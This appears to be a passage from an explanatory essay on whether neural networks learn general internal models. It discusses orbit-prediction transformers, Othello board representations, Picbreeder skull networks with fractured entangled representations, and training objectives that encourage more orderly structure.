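This result is compatible with the theorem of Richens and colleagues because the two use "world model" differently. In the theorem, it means an accurate estimate of what happens next, which the orbit transformer has. Vafa and colleagues mean a compact description of the situation that the network can apply to new questions. Good performance can therefore require accurate estimates of what happens next without requiring such a description. The theorem also concerns agents that pursue goals, while the orbit transformer only predicts.

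In a reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the way Vafa and colleagues encoded positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so nothing in the input showed which bins were close together. The transformer learned this only roughly, which made distances hard to calculate. Liu and colleagues instead used the coordinates themselves, and added noise to past positions during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

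This produced accurate predictions but still not Newton's law. Which description the network learned depended on how many past positions it could use. The table shows how well a linear probe could recover two kinds of quantity from the network's internal activity, where 1 is perfect:

| Past positions available | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
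| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse and continue it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did, but with two it seems to calculate the force, as Newton did. The ellipse method predicted more accurately because it was less sensitive to noise. Choosing the network with the lowest prediction error would therefore have selected the less general method, which counts against the argument that the last gains in prediction require the deepest understanding.

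Every orbit in Liu and colleagues' data was an exact ellipse, so nothing in training contradicted Kepler's method. Data from planets that pulled noticeably on one another would have contradicted it, and the argument from difficulty predicts that such data would favour Newton's law. Neither paper tested this, since Vafa and colleagues also left out forces between planets. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would perform better in situations unlike its training data.

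### Board positions in Othello models

Experiments with the board game Othello seem at first to support the opposite view. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which Li and others trained a transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. Although the model was never given the board, learning to predict moves led it to encode the positions of the pieces in its internal features.

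Researchers later found that the transformer worked out the state of the board using many local rules. One rule applied only when a player had just moved to square A4 and both B4 and C4 were occupied. A person would use one general rule about capturing pieces anywhere on the board.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether Othello models use the board position when they learn a new task. They fine-tuned each model on small datasets in which every board had a random label, 0 or 1, and checked its predictions for other games. A model that relies on the board should predict the same label for two games that lead to the same board, and should usually be able to predict different labels for different boards. On scales where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 on the first test and 0.62 on the second, while an untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84. In the four other network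 designs tested, training improved the first score but lowered the second.

The models treated different boards as the same when those boards allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places but still produced the correct set of legal moves. This directly supports the sufficiency argument, since the models relied most on the distinctions that their training objective required.

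The two findings are compatible, because a probe can show that a network's features contain the board without showing that the network will use the board in a new task. In Vafa and colleagues' experiments, models that scored better on the researchers' test did adapt better to new tasks, such as judging which player had more pieces.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues argue that a network can perform perfectly even when its solution is disorganised. Their example comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. A small network drew each picture by turning each pixel's coordinates into a colour. An evolutionary algorithm made random changes to the networks behind the chosen pictures, without aiming at any particular image, and one line of descent eventually produced a picture of a skull.

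Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train a network of equivalent design to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical, but the networks differ inside:

- **The Picbreeder network** represents the skull's symmetry early and reuses it for both sides. Some units correspond to features such as the eyes or mouth, and changing a single weight can widen the mouth while leaving a recognisable skull.
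- **The network trained by gradient descent** shows no symmetry until its final layer. Changing any one weight distorts the picture in a meaningless way.

They call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network do the same job, and entangled because unrelated features interfere with one another.

This supports the premise that performance doesn't determine how a network works inside, but it is weaker evidence about generalisation. Training covered every pixel, so the network had no new inputs to handle and would have gained nothing from representing symmetry. People may also have favoured symmetrical pictures on Picbreeder, which would have selected for order directly.

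Kumar and colleagues look for similar signs in language models. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three attempts, but got the same sum wrong three times when the items were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 made no such mistake, but its answers alone can't show whether it learned one general method of adding or enough separate methods to cover both cases. Kumar and colleagues suggest that far more varied data might unify a fractured network, perhaps through a process like grokking, but they did not test this.

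Follow-up work suggests that gradient descent doesn't always produce disordered networks. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the Picbreeder network's wiring but trained it by gradient descent from new random weights, and its internal structure became partly symmetrical. They also made ordinary networks more orderly by repeatedly removing units that duplicated others and retraining the rest. This worked best at a particular depth for each picture, much as structural grokking succeeded only at intermediate depths.

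Open-ended search doesn't guarantee a well-organized network either. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated Picbreeder with AI models choosing the pictures. The resulting network for drawing a skull was less fractured than the one trained by gradient descent, but its parts didn't correspond neatly to eyes or a mouth.

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) changed the training objective instead. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's internal activity, and rewarded the first for activity that was easy to compress. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly was more orderly inside than one trained only to match the picture.

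They also applied the method to grokking, where generalisation is measurable. On division modulo 97, a transformer with weight decay reached 99% validation accuracy in about a twelfth as many steps when they added the new objective. Without weight decay, the reduction was more than a hundredfold. These figures don't include the work of training the second network.

This is better evidence than the skull that orderly internal activity helps a network generalise, though it comes from one small task with an exact general solution. It also shows that a developer who wants a network to learn a general rule can reward the network for properties that such a rule is likely to have. This may work much faster than training longer on accuracy alone.
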